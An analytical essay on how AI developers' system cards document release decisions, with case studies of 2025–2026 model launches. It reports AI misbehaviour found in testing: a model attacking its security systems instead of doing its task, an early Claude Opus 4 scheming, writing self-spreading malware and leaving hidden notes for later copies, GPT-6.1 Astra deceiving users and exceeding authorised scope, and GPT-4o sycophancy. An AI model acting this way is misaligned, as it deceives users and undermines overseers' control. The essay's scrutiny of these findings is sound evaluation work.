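*Path to Astra* came out on 1 September 2026, two days before the model, so it proves that certain results existed before the launch, which a card published on launch day can't do. By then, OpenAI had found that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59%. OpenAI had also used a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the security systems around it instead of solving its assigned task. Sol tried to do this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

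Comparing this document with the card also shows that some testing continued very late. On 1 September, OpenAI had already judged the safeguards sufficient but was still "performing a new wave of red-teaming", meaning simulated attacks on the model. In the card two days later, OpenAI described new rounds of this testing as complete. A bad result in those two days could still have delayed the launch, since OpenAI had promised only that Astra would be available "soon". But the company would have had to retract its public statement that the safeguards were sufficient.

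Two days also gave outsiders little chance to object, because most of them couldn't use the model yet and OpenAI was saving the details for the card. Some of the explanation came even later, on 9 September, when OpenAI clarified how the test based on the Hugging Face incident related to Astra's training. It had announced the perfect score eight days earlier.

Dates are better at ruling things out than at proving them. A card published after the release can't have informed the public beforehand, but the developer may have had the results before then, as OpenAI apparently did for some of its testing of deep research. A card published on the day of release doesn't show that the public had time to use it or that the developer considered the results. The dates of the individual tests would be more useful, especially alongside the date of the decision. If a developer finished a test after deciding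 to release, the result can't have influenced that decision, although it could still have led the developer to reverse it. The British lawmakers were therefore right to ask Google for exact testing timelines, like the one SecureBio later published for GPT-6.2 Astra, as well as a faster report.

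## What system cards say about the decision: evidence from their text

A developer could clear up most of what the dates leave open by adding a few sentences to the card that name the people who decided to release the model, list the other plans they considered, and give the result that would have changed their minds. Lack of room can't be the obstacle, since Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model with different safeguards) runs to more than 200 pages, 27 of them on the model's welfare. On page 13, Anthropic says in one sentence that input from outside testers contributes to its "launch decision-making", and refers readers to another document for more on how it gets that input.

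### What researchers have looked for

*What's Documented in AI?*, a 2024 study by Weixin Liang and co-authors, examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. It found that the cards varied widely in how informative they were, according to *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a 2026 article from the AI Research Center. Developers were least likely to complete the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact.

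Completion measures whether information is present. If someone uploads a model, runs one benchmark the next day and adds the score, the evaluation section is no longer empty, but the score played no part in the decision to upload. Anyone can put a model on Hugging Face, so many of these cards have no formal release decision behind them. The study is useful as a history of documentation habits, but it has little bearing on how a large developer decides to launch a model.

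A more recent comparison of system cards, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, sets that card beside four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, assessed transparency, verifiability and reporting practices. Verifying a reported score, however, does not show that anyone would have acted on a different one.

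*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) is the study that comes closest to examining the release decision. It covers eight documents: three OpenAI cards, two Anthropic cards, a card and a safety report for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta's report on Muse Spark. Samadi asks whether an outsider can follow the developer's reasoning from the tested capability through the threshold, safeguards and remaining risk to the decision to deploy. The method is close reading, so there are no scores or percentages, and another reader might judge some of the documents differently.

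Anthropic's Claude 4 card does well on this test because an outsider can see how uncertainty led to the safeguards. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it applied the stricter protections because it couldn't rule that out. The lighter protections for Claude Sonnet 4 are some evidence that a different finding led to different treatment.

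Samadi also approves of the structure of Meta's report. Meta stated that Muse Spark had probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and that the safeguards reduced the risk to a level it considered acceptable for use in its Meta AI product. Meta presented the report as the evidence that informed its launch decision.

OpenAI's GPT-4o card is easier to read but harder to check. OpenAI rated the model's overall risk as medium because its highest category rating was medium, for persuasion. Samadi worries that readers will remember the label and forget the threshold and test design behind it. In the later o1 card, OpenAI cautioned that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risk, since better prompting or further training might bring out more ability. It also cautioned that it had tested a near-final version of the model.

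Samadi's standard is good for judging an argument but less useful for identifying a decision record, because a capable writer could produce a complete chain from evidence to conclusion a week after the launch. Meta describes its report as the evidence that informed the decision, which is a historical claim that the report's clear structure can't confirm.

### Three cards and six questions

A decision record would show which threshold applied, where the model fell relative to it, who decided, what else they considered, who disagreed, and which result would have led to another decision. The table covers these six points for three system cards from autumn 2026. Its entries come from the passages where each developer sums up its conclusions, since a customer or regulator would look there first. For GPT-6 Astra, they also come from the account of internal deployment.

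| | GPT-6 Astra, by OpenAI | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, by Anthropic | GPT-6.2, as quoted by Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Critical for cyberattacks: finding and exploiting new flaws "without a person guiding each step" | For novel weapons (CB-2): "functionally replacing rare expert talent" | Critical for cyberattacks; High for biology and chemistry; High for AI self-improvement |
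| **Result** | "meets our Critical threshold" | "falls short of the CB-2 threshold" | Astra meets all three; Sol, its cheaper sibling, misses the last |
| **Decision-maker** | "we" | "we judge" | "we determined" |
| **Alternatives** | For internal use, "an initial period of restricted deployment" | Two levels of safeguards, and "a wider safety margin" for cyber filters | None stated |
| **Dissent** | None stated | None stated; outside findings "consistent with this assessment" | None stated |
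| **Result that would have changed the decision** | Failure on "blocking" alignment tests, for internal use only | None stated | None stated |

The developers answer the first two questions well. Anthropic explains its threshold in terms a non-specialist can follow, saying that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon but can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

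OpenAI's "we determined" could refer to the Safety Advisory Group, to the leadership that can overrule it, or to both in agreement, so the phrase doesn't show whether leadership accepted the group's advice.

The absence of reported dissent is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, agreed with its finding that the risk from automated AI research remained low. It also gave Claude its own section, "Claude's review of this assessment", in the alignment chapter. The contents page lists no similar section for employees who disagreed with the assessment or the launch.

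Anthropic gives the most information about alternatives. Because the model had become better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the filters that screen cyber requests and accepted that they would keep blocking some harmless work. This is a real choice with a stated reason and drawback, but it concerns how strict the filters should be and assumes that the model will launch.

Astra had to pass "blocking" alignment tests before staff could use it, which is the closest thing in the table to a decision rule. OpenAI also reports that it paused internal work that didn't meet its new safeguards until the work met them. But these rules governed the model's use inside the company, and the passages don't include a pass mark.

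Google DeepMind describes its model cards, including the one for its current Gemini 4 Argon, as "simple, structured overviews of how an advanced AI model was designed and evaluated". That description doesn't mention release decisions, whereas Anthropic describes its own cards as covering deployment decisions, according to the AI Research Center's article.

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published most of its reasoning outside the model's card. The card reported that the model had reached none of Google's Critical Capability Levels, its equivalent of thresholds. A separate report defined those levels and explained why Google considered the model acceptable to deploy. Samadi reads the two together and finds a more serious case than the card makes alone. It would be unfair to fault Google for leaving out of one document what it published in another, but someone who reads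 only the card sees the result without the standard used to judge it.

### Classifying a model and choosing to release it

System cards contain many sentences like "We determined that the model meets the threshold," which readers can easily mistake for explanations of why the developer released the model. Such a sentence describes only the model, and would be just as true if the developer had withheld it. "We released it because its safeguards were strong enough" does explain the developer's decision, and the reason it gives could turn out to be false or incomplete.

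In its summary for GPT-6.2, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and is "therefore the first model we are deploying externally" at that level. The "therefore" explains only why Astra is the first such model, taking OpenAI's decision to deploy it as given.

Classifying Astra as Critical changed what OpenAI had to do, because its framework requires safeguards at that level even for internal use. Before release, the company also has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. In the card for the preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI made that judgment in a few words, writing that it had put safeguards in place "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". To understand the decision, a reader would have to know how much remaining risk would have been too much for the safeguards to count as sufficient.

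OpenAI also wrote in the same card that it was "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and biology. A developer can treat a model as dangerous without having established that it is, so this wording records a precaution, which is partly a choice. OpenAI later announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", a weaker claim than the Astra card's statement that the model "meets" the threshold. In that announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its conclusion "last night". Developers rarely date a judgment so exactly, but this date is for the classification, and OpenAI could have decided whether to release the model at any time afterwards.

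A developer that classifies its model above a threshold takes on extra work and worse publicity, so the classification is fairly credible. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in self-improvement "rather than dodging". A finding that a model falls just short of a threshold spares the developer that work and publicity, so readers have more reason to ask how the developer reached it.

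For example, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Fable 5.1 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. In 2025, uncertainty about a threshold had led it to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic was less uncertain in 2026, or if the newer threshold requires a different standard of proof. But the summary doesn't specify how much uncertainty would have led to stronger safeguards, which a reader would need to know to compare the two decisions.

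Some sentences in system cards record a developer's choice and connect it to a finding. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview card, which has a section called "Release decision process", that the model's increased capabilities "led us to decide not to make it generally available". OpenAI reported that it had adjusted the GPT-6.2 models' refusals "after observing regressions" in their resistance to jailbreaks.

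In the launch announcement for the next Claude models, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic writes that Fable's safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity allow it to offer the model to all users. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, which is the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic's behaviour supports its stated reason, because it does restrict the version without the full safeguards. That reason explains who gets which version, but not why Anthropic launched either of them on 9 November. The lower prices and faster output advertised in the same announcement suggest that commercial reasons played a part.

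OpenAI was more open about mixed motives in 2023. According to Samadi, it said in the GPT-4 card that it had balanced reducing the risks of deployment against enabling beneficial uses and learning from deployment. This statement is vague and includes no rule for striking the balance, but in it OpenAI at least acknowledged that considerations other than safety favored release, which a list of thresholds and test scores leaves out.

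### Do the results support the conclusions?

Critics of system cards often complain that the published tests don't support the conclusions that developers draw from them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe". He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, and he agrees that the model shouldn't count as crossing CB-2, but he objects that he can't see what would have counted as crossing it.

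The biology results he quotes from the card show the problem. Teams used Mythos 5.2 on one task about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Each task had 16 participants, and 13 in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

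Those numbers suggest a substantial and growing contribution. But no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. Since CB-2 is about replacing rare experts, poor judgment is a good reason to place the model below it. The published evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion to some extent.

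Mowshowitz asks for "clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Without it, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a best feasibility score of 5 or an estimate of 30 days would have changed the classification, or whether any result of this exercise could have. He expects the models to keep improving gradually and isn't convinced that the method will catch the important step in advance.

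Mowshowitz disagrees outright with Anthropic about a second threshold, Autonomy Threat Model 2. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI R&D inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks the model should have crossed the threshold, but Anthropic decided that it had not. METR's estimate can't settle the dispute unless both sides know what factor, measured in what way, would be enough.

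OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) partly answers the criticism. It lists some tests under headings such as "Evaluations used to assess Critical biological capabilities" and others under "Additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results were supposed to bear on a threshold. This simple practice is valuable because a long list of tests can otherwise give the impression that all of them mattered.

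Some of the most interesting results in system cards probably didn't affect the release decision. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model can predict if an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI uses the word "exploratory" for this test and for EUREKA-Bench, which measures whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. If the word means what it seems to, even an excellent score would not have moved the model to a higher level, although these tests may count in future.

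Even readers who know which tests counted can't tell how the results determined the classification. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than before on the tests for High biological capability and slightly better on those for Critical. He doubted that the models deserved the Critical label in biology, but wasn't sure. He had read the section closely and has reviewed many of these cards, so if he couldn't settle the classification from the published results, most readers probably can't either.

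Developers can reply that they also rely on evidence they don't publish. OpenAI cited "expert assessments" alongside its test results when it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the Fable 5.1 card and referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report, which it has published in redacted form. Some of this evidence could be dangerous to publish, such as a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapons-related task.

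This is a reasonable defence of the conclusions, but if unpublished evidence tipped the decision, the card leaves out part of the reason for it and can't be the full record. The AI Research Center points out in its article that a developer can withhold a finding and still disclose what kind of evidence it is withholding, why, and who can see it. Anthropic partly does this in the Fable 5.1 card by explaining that recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made the company more uncertain, so readers know which way the evidence moved its estimate and roughly why.

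But secrecy doesn't explain every gap. Anthropic also tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and its score fell within the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" and published its reasons. The test appeared to be saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for their scores to distinguish them, and the targets were simulated people.

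Both are sensible reasons to distrust a high score, but they would apply to any high score on the same test. It is therefore hard to see how any result on this test alone could have placed the model in Tier 2. The test could still have some value, because a low score might have been reassuring and a high one could prompt a better test.

The cards most often leave out the standard for the decision, and confidentiality is a weak reason for omitting it. Disclosing that a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 would have triggered CB-2 wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. A developer might worry that future models will learn the figure and deliberately score below it, which is a fair concern when models can recognise tests, but it could still show the figure to an outside reviewer. If there is no figure and the decision rests on expert judgment, the developer could say so, and readers would then want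 to know whose judgment it was and whether the experts agreed.

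## Releases that were stopped, delayed or narrowed after a finding

A developer that hasn't published its standard can still show that it has one by changing its plans when a result is bad. OpenAI and Anthropic have together changed at least six releases for safety or security reasons. In each case the company might also have had other motives, such as saving money, responding to a competitor, attracting attention or satisfying a government.

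### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version of it. Research groups usually published their models in full at the time, but OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI explained in blog posts why it was releasing GPT-2 in stages, since system cards did not exist yet. Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt, and the announcement did get more attention than a routine publication would have. By November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August, so there was little to gain by holding it back. The staged release is decent evidence that a worry about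 misuse changed OpenAI's plans, but that worry was a forecast based little on test results.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because the model schemed and deceived so often when doing so would help it reach a goal. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Anthropic reported the advice in its Claude 4 system card.

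It is less clear whether Apollo's advice changed Anthropic's plans. Developers don't usually intend to release early checkpoints, and Anthropic's own testers had already found that this one followed harmful instructions too readily, so Anthropic had a reason to fix it even without Apollo's tests. Anthropic wrote in the card that it had trained the model further to correct this problem, and was confident that the changes had also largely addressed Apollo's concerns.

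The weapons tests had a clearer effect. They led Anthropic to put Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections as a precaution, when all its earlier models had been at level 2. Anthropic's 2025 policy set yes-or-no thresholds, and the company later explained that its cards in those years focused on whether a test could "rule out" a threshold. Failing to rule one out could therefore lead to stricter protections.

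Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 but kept it at level 2. Competition, publicity and government pressure were the same for both models, so they can't easily explain why only Opus 4 got stricter safeguards. Opus 4 was more expensive and probably had fewer users, so the new filters would have inconvenienced fewer people, which might explain some of the difference. Anthropic also said at the time that adopting the protections early would simplify later releases. But the weapons tests are still the most likely reason for the difference.

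### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic found in testing that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It gave the model only to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity work. Anthropic had never published a system card for a model it was not making generally available, so general release was presumably the default.

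The card's section on the release decision is closer to a decision record than most cards are. Anthropic describes what the model could do and explains that the same abilities would help attackers if everyone had them. It then says that "based on these findings" it chose a small number of partners. It doesn't name the people who made the choice or discuss other options, such as a general release with filters on hacking requests.

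In a footnote, Anthropic says that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy assessment on the following pages gave no grounds for the restriction. It covers known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned models, and AI that speeds up research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk was low in all of these areas, although it was less confident about AI research than it had been for any earlier model. It thought the risk from new weapons would remain low even after a general release. The hacking tests, which led to the restriction, are in a separate chapter.

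One could read the footnote as an admission that the policy failed. Anthropic presents the Responsible Scaling Policy as its framework for decisions about developing and deploying AI, but the policy played no part in one of the most cautious release decisions the company had made. It would have allowed Anthropic's leaders to sell the model to everyone. Different leaders, or the same ones under more commercial pressure, could choose differently for a later model with the same abilities without breaking a rule.

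A defender of Anthropic would reply that a safety policy sets a minimum, and that nobody can list every danger in advance. A company that restricted models only when its own rules required it would have released this one. The footnote is also fairly believable, since Anthropic could have gained some good publicity by crediting its policy with the decision.

I find the defence convincing as a judgment of what Anthropic did in April.

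The criticism matters more to anyone trying to predict what the company will do next, because Anthropic hasn't stated what level of hacking ability leads to a restricted release. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much weaker Mythos Preview would have had to be for Anthropic to sell it to everyone.

The footnote rules out the Responsible Scaling Policy as the source of the restriction, but it leaves open whether Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a second policy it uses to meet legal requirements, played a part. That framework's definition of catastrophic risk includes a billion dollars of financial damage, and a model that can break into major operating systems might well contribute to damage on that scale.

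Anthropic also changed the heading of the policy assessment from "Release decision process", used in earlier cards, to "RSP risk assessment process". It explained that it had not released this model and that the assessment also informs other decisions, such as whether to continue training. The new heading is more accurate. A reader of the older cards could easily have assumed that the assessment was the whole release decision.

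Anthropic wrote that the decision was "largely" due to the model's hacking abilities, so the company may have had other motives too. A very large model can be too expensive to serve to millions of people, and the section on the release decision doesn't discuss capacity or price. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. Competition is a poor explanation, though, since Anthropic was keeping its best model from most of its paying customers.

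### GPT-5.6, June 2026

OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 after the US government asked it to. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that the model would go first to a short list of trusted partners. The government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The request came from conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology.

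OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, 15 days after Altman's message, so the request affected both the timing and the audience of the release. Officials were worried about what people could do with such a capable model, but it isn't clear that any particular test result prompted them to act. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, but it had been releasing models with that rating since February, so the rating alone doesn't explain why this launch was different.

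Government pressure is the main explanation for this cautious release, though in other cases it is usually only an alternative explanation. The officials may have seen worrying results, in which case a finding affected the release indirectly. To tell, an outsider would need to know the government's reasons as well as OpenAI's. Stan describes the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. If so, no similar request can have prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April.

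### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had firmer evidence from expert-led tests, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

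Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", so someone outside the company knew about the delay at the time. The length of the delay is hard to measure because OpenAI had not published a launch date. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. The finding can't have delayed the launch by much more than that, but the delay could have been much shorter.

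The two-week training pause is good evidence that an incident can interrupt training, but weak evidence about the effect of the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave two reasons for slowing down: the break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that the pause had followed the break-in and was meant to secure the training systems. Astra had played no part in the break-in.

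Other changes are easier to attribute. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI already required monitoring of training and tests that used tools. On 7 August, after the finding, it extended the requirement to everything Astra did with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

The finding also affected customers. OpenAI at first offered the most advanced cybersecurity uses only to a small group of testers, and it warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this could include long-running tasks unrelated to security. If OpenAI had wanted only to look careful, it could have chosen measures that disrupted customers less.

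OpenAI gave most of these reasons in posts before the launch. Its *Safety overview* (2026), which also opens the system card, reports that Astra met the Critical threshold and that OpenAI "accordingly" strengthened its protections. The overview doesn't mention that the finding also delayed the launch.

Publicity is a plausible additional motive, since OpenAI spent four weeks telling potential customers how capable its next model was. Government pressure is also hard to dismiss, despite the word "voluntarily", because after the request in June OpenAI had good reason to expect officials to object if it didn't slow down by itself. But OpenAI's own framework also required stronger safeguards at the Critical level, which is probably enough to explain most of what it did.

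Anthropic had found similar abilities in Mythos Preview five months earlier. It had no applicable requirement in its Responsible Scaling Policy and gave the model only to selected partners. OpenAI did have a requirement, and within weeks it was offering its model to the public with safeguards. The comparison shows that a written threshold can lead to general release as well as hinder it. It doesn't show that OpenAI was less careful, because safeguards may have improved in the meantime.

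### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope of what the user had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

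OpenAI cancelled the release, making this the only one of the six cases in which a finding changed whether a model came out. The cancellation applied to one version. Jackson reported that OpenAI would keep building on the same base model while working on the failings, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later. To a customer, this might have looked much like a delay of a few weeks.

OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, the day the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, and the reasons come from Jain's statements to the press. OpenAI appears never to have published a system card or test scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, and it describes its system card website as covering "deployed AI systems". On 26 October it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The addendum has sections on respecting restrictions and on deceiving users, which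 are close to the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly. The highlights of the later GPT-6.2 card, as Mowshowitz lists them, compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra and omit GPT-6.1 Astra.

Without the scores, nobody outside OpenAI can judge how large the regressions were or how far the model fell below the company's standard. Researchers raised this the day after the cancellation, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said OpenAI had not publicly defined the criteria, and he asked for a way to determine how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed with withholding the model but said the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

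Jackson's evidence suggests that the cancellation was not a publicity stunt, though he predicted that some people would call it one. Investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and OpenAI was due to hold its developer conference the next day, so a company looking for attention would probably have chosen a better time.

It is harder to rule out that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it had little to lose by doing so. The model may have been only slightly better than the one already on sale, which an outsider can't check without test results. OpenAI was also under pressure over earlier incidents, including one in which its agents accessed Australian government medical data, so another misbehaving model would have been more damaging in September than in the spring.

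The finding can still matter under that pressure, because a bad result matters more when the stakes are higher. In the worked example, a flag from the weak test left the probability of danger at about 14%, below the 17% at which the developer would withhold the model. If the loss from an unsafe release rises from 50 to 70, the cut-off falls to 12.5%, and the developer would withhold the model after the same flag. Public pressure and the test results could both have been necessary for the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

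### Counting the cases

| Release | What a finding changed | Where the developer gave its reasons | What a system card alone can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | When, and which version | Blog posts | Nothing, since system cards did not exist |
| Claude Opus 4 | How: stricter safeguards | System card | The change and the reason given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | To whom | System card | The change and the reason given |
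| GPT-5.6 | Unclear, since the government asked for the change | A message to staff, reported in the press | No link to a finding is established |
| GPT-6 Astra | How, to whom and, by OpenAI's account, when | Posts before launch and the system card | The stronger safeguards and the reason for them |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether | Statements to the press | Nothing, since OpenAI appears not to have published one |

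A finding changed the release in five of the six cases, if OpenAI's forecast about GPT-2 counts as a finding. A reader could establish three of the five from the system cards alone: Claude Opus 4, Mythos Preview and, in part, GPT-6 Astra. In all three, the developer still released the model to somebody. The evidence for the outright cancellation and for the delay to GPT-6 Astra comes mainly from blog posts and the press.

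Even the three cases in the cards depend on the developer's own account of its motives. The companies' actions support those accounts to different degrees. Anthropic treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently on the same day, which is hard to explain without the test results. It also withheld Mythos Preview from customers who would have paid for it, although the cost of running the model might partly explain that decision.

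These five cases cannot show how often findings change releases, because they are few and depend on what companies and journalists chose to publish. But they do count against the strongest sceptical view, that developers always release regardless of test results. A single genuine cancellation would refute that view, and GPT-6.1 Astra is probably one.

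## Releases that went ahead despite an adverse finding

OpenAI has also released models despite adverse findings, and it usually published those findings itself. A company that disclosed less would supply fewer such cases, so the fact that these all come from OpenAI doesn't show that it does this more than other companies.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

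OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explained what had happened. Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. But experienced staff also talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some had said that this one felt slightly off. None of them had named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

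OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". In a blog post the same day, the programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting its automated tests and A/B results override the testers' vibe checks (Willison, 2025).

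The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests partly measure the same kind of rating. A model trained on these ratings will tend to score well on them even if it doesn't serve users well.

This account is closer to a decision record than most system cards. OpenAI gives the option it rejected, the evidence on each side and why it chose as it did. It reports unease among its own staff, which it did not do in the summaries of its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 cards. It also explains that the "blocking" safety tests, which could have stopped the launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track general progress. So in April 2025 a bad deception score would probably not have stopped a launch by itself, and the test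 was of very little use for that decision, however accurate it was.

The account still leaves out who made the decision, how many testers were uneasy, and whether any of them advised against launching. OpenAI wrote it eight days after the rollout began, knowing how things had turned out, and hindsight can make a vague remark about tone look like a warning. But the phrase "only on the subjective flags" also makes the launch sound more reasonable than it might have seemed to the testers. Their notes from before 24 April would be better evidence on both points.

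If the update had gone a little less badly, OpenAI might not have published an account of it. The company had expected a subtle change and didn't announce it proactively. It said it described its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches".

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Seventeen months later it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over deception, which is consistent with that promise, but its next release for ChatGPT's free users is harder to reconcile with it.

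### GPT-6 Luna and users under 18

In ChatGPT, free users get GPT-6 Luna and paying users get GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI started moving free users to Luna on 8 October 2026, a day after publishing the system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

OpenAI reported in the card that Luna did significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, on several safety tests. The scores below come from *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The last two columns assume that a score is the share of answers that broke none of OpenAI's content rules, as it was in the company's August card.

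| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, general | 0.932 | 0.901 | 6.8% | 9.9% |
| Gore, general | 0.867 | 0.812 | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| Sexual content, general | 0.971 | 0.899 | 2.9% | 10.1% |
| Emotional reliance, under 18 | 0.927 | 0.734 | 7.3% | 26.6% |

The test in the last row roughly measures whether the model lets a teenager become too emotionally dependent on it. Luna and Sol also got significantly worse on the under-18 tests for sexual content and age-restricted content, and Luna got significantly worse on the one for gore as well.

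OpenAI gave several reasons for not being alarmed. The new models are more willing to answer informational questions about sensitive subjects, and human reviewers found that most of the answers that broke the rules were not very serious. An additional classifier screens the model's answers to minors and blocks some of them. OpenAI also warned that the scores don't show how often an ordinary user would get a bad answer, because it had picked hard cases for these tests and had run some of them without the product's other protections.

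These are decent reasons for the sexual content scores. A 16-year-old who asks a factual question about contraception should get an answer, and a model can get a high safety score by refusing so much that it is useless. But a teenager who tells a chatbot that it is their only friend isn't asking for information, so it is hard to see how a greater willingness to give it could more than triple the emotional reliance failures. It is also unclear how well a classifier can catch emotional reliance, because it can build up over weeks of messages that each look harmless.

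Describing the severity as low can also leave out a few serious violations. If 97 of 100 rule-breaking answers are trivial, a reviewer could truthfully call the severity low overall, but a parent would want to know about the other three.

The classifier only helps if ChatGPT has identified the user as a minor. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) tested this with more than 4,000 prompts, before and after OpenAI launched protections for teenagers on 18 August. Testers who had registered as adults never got the teenage version, even after they told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged this. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual roleplay, which supports OpenAI's argument that the product is safer than the bare model. But it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person, and it failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter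 of the cases that called for it.

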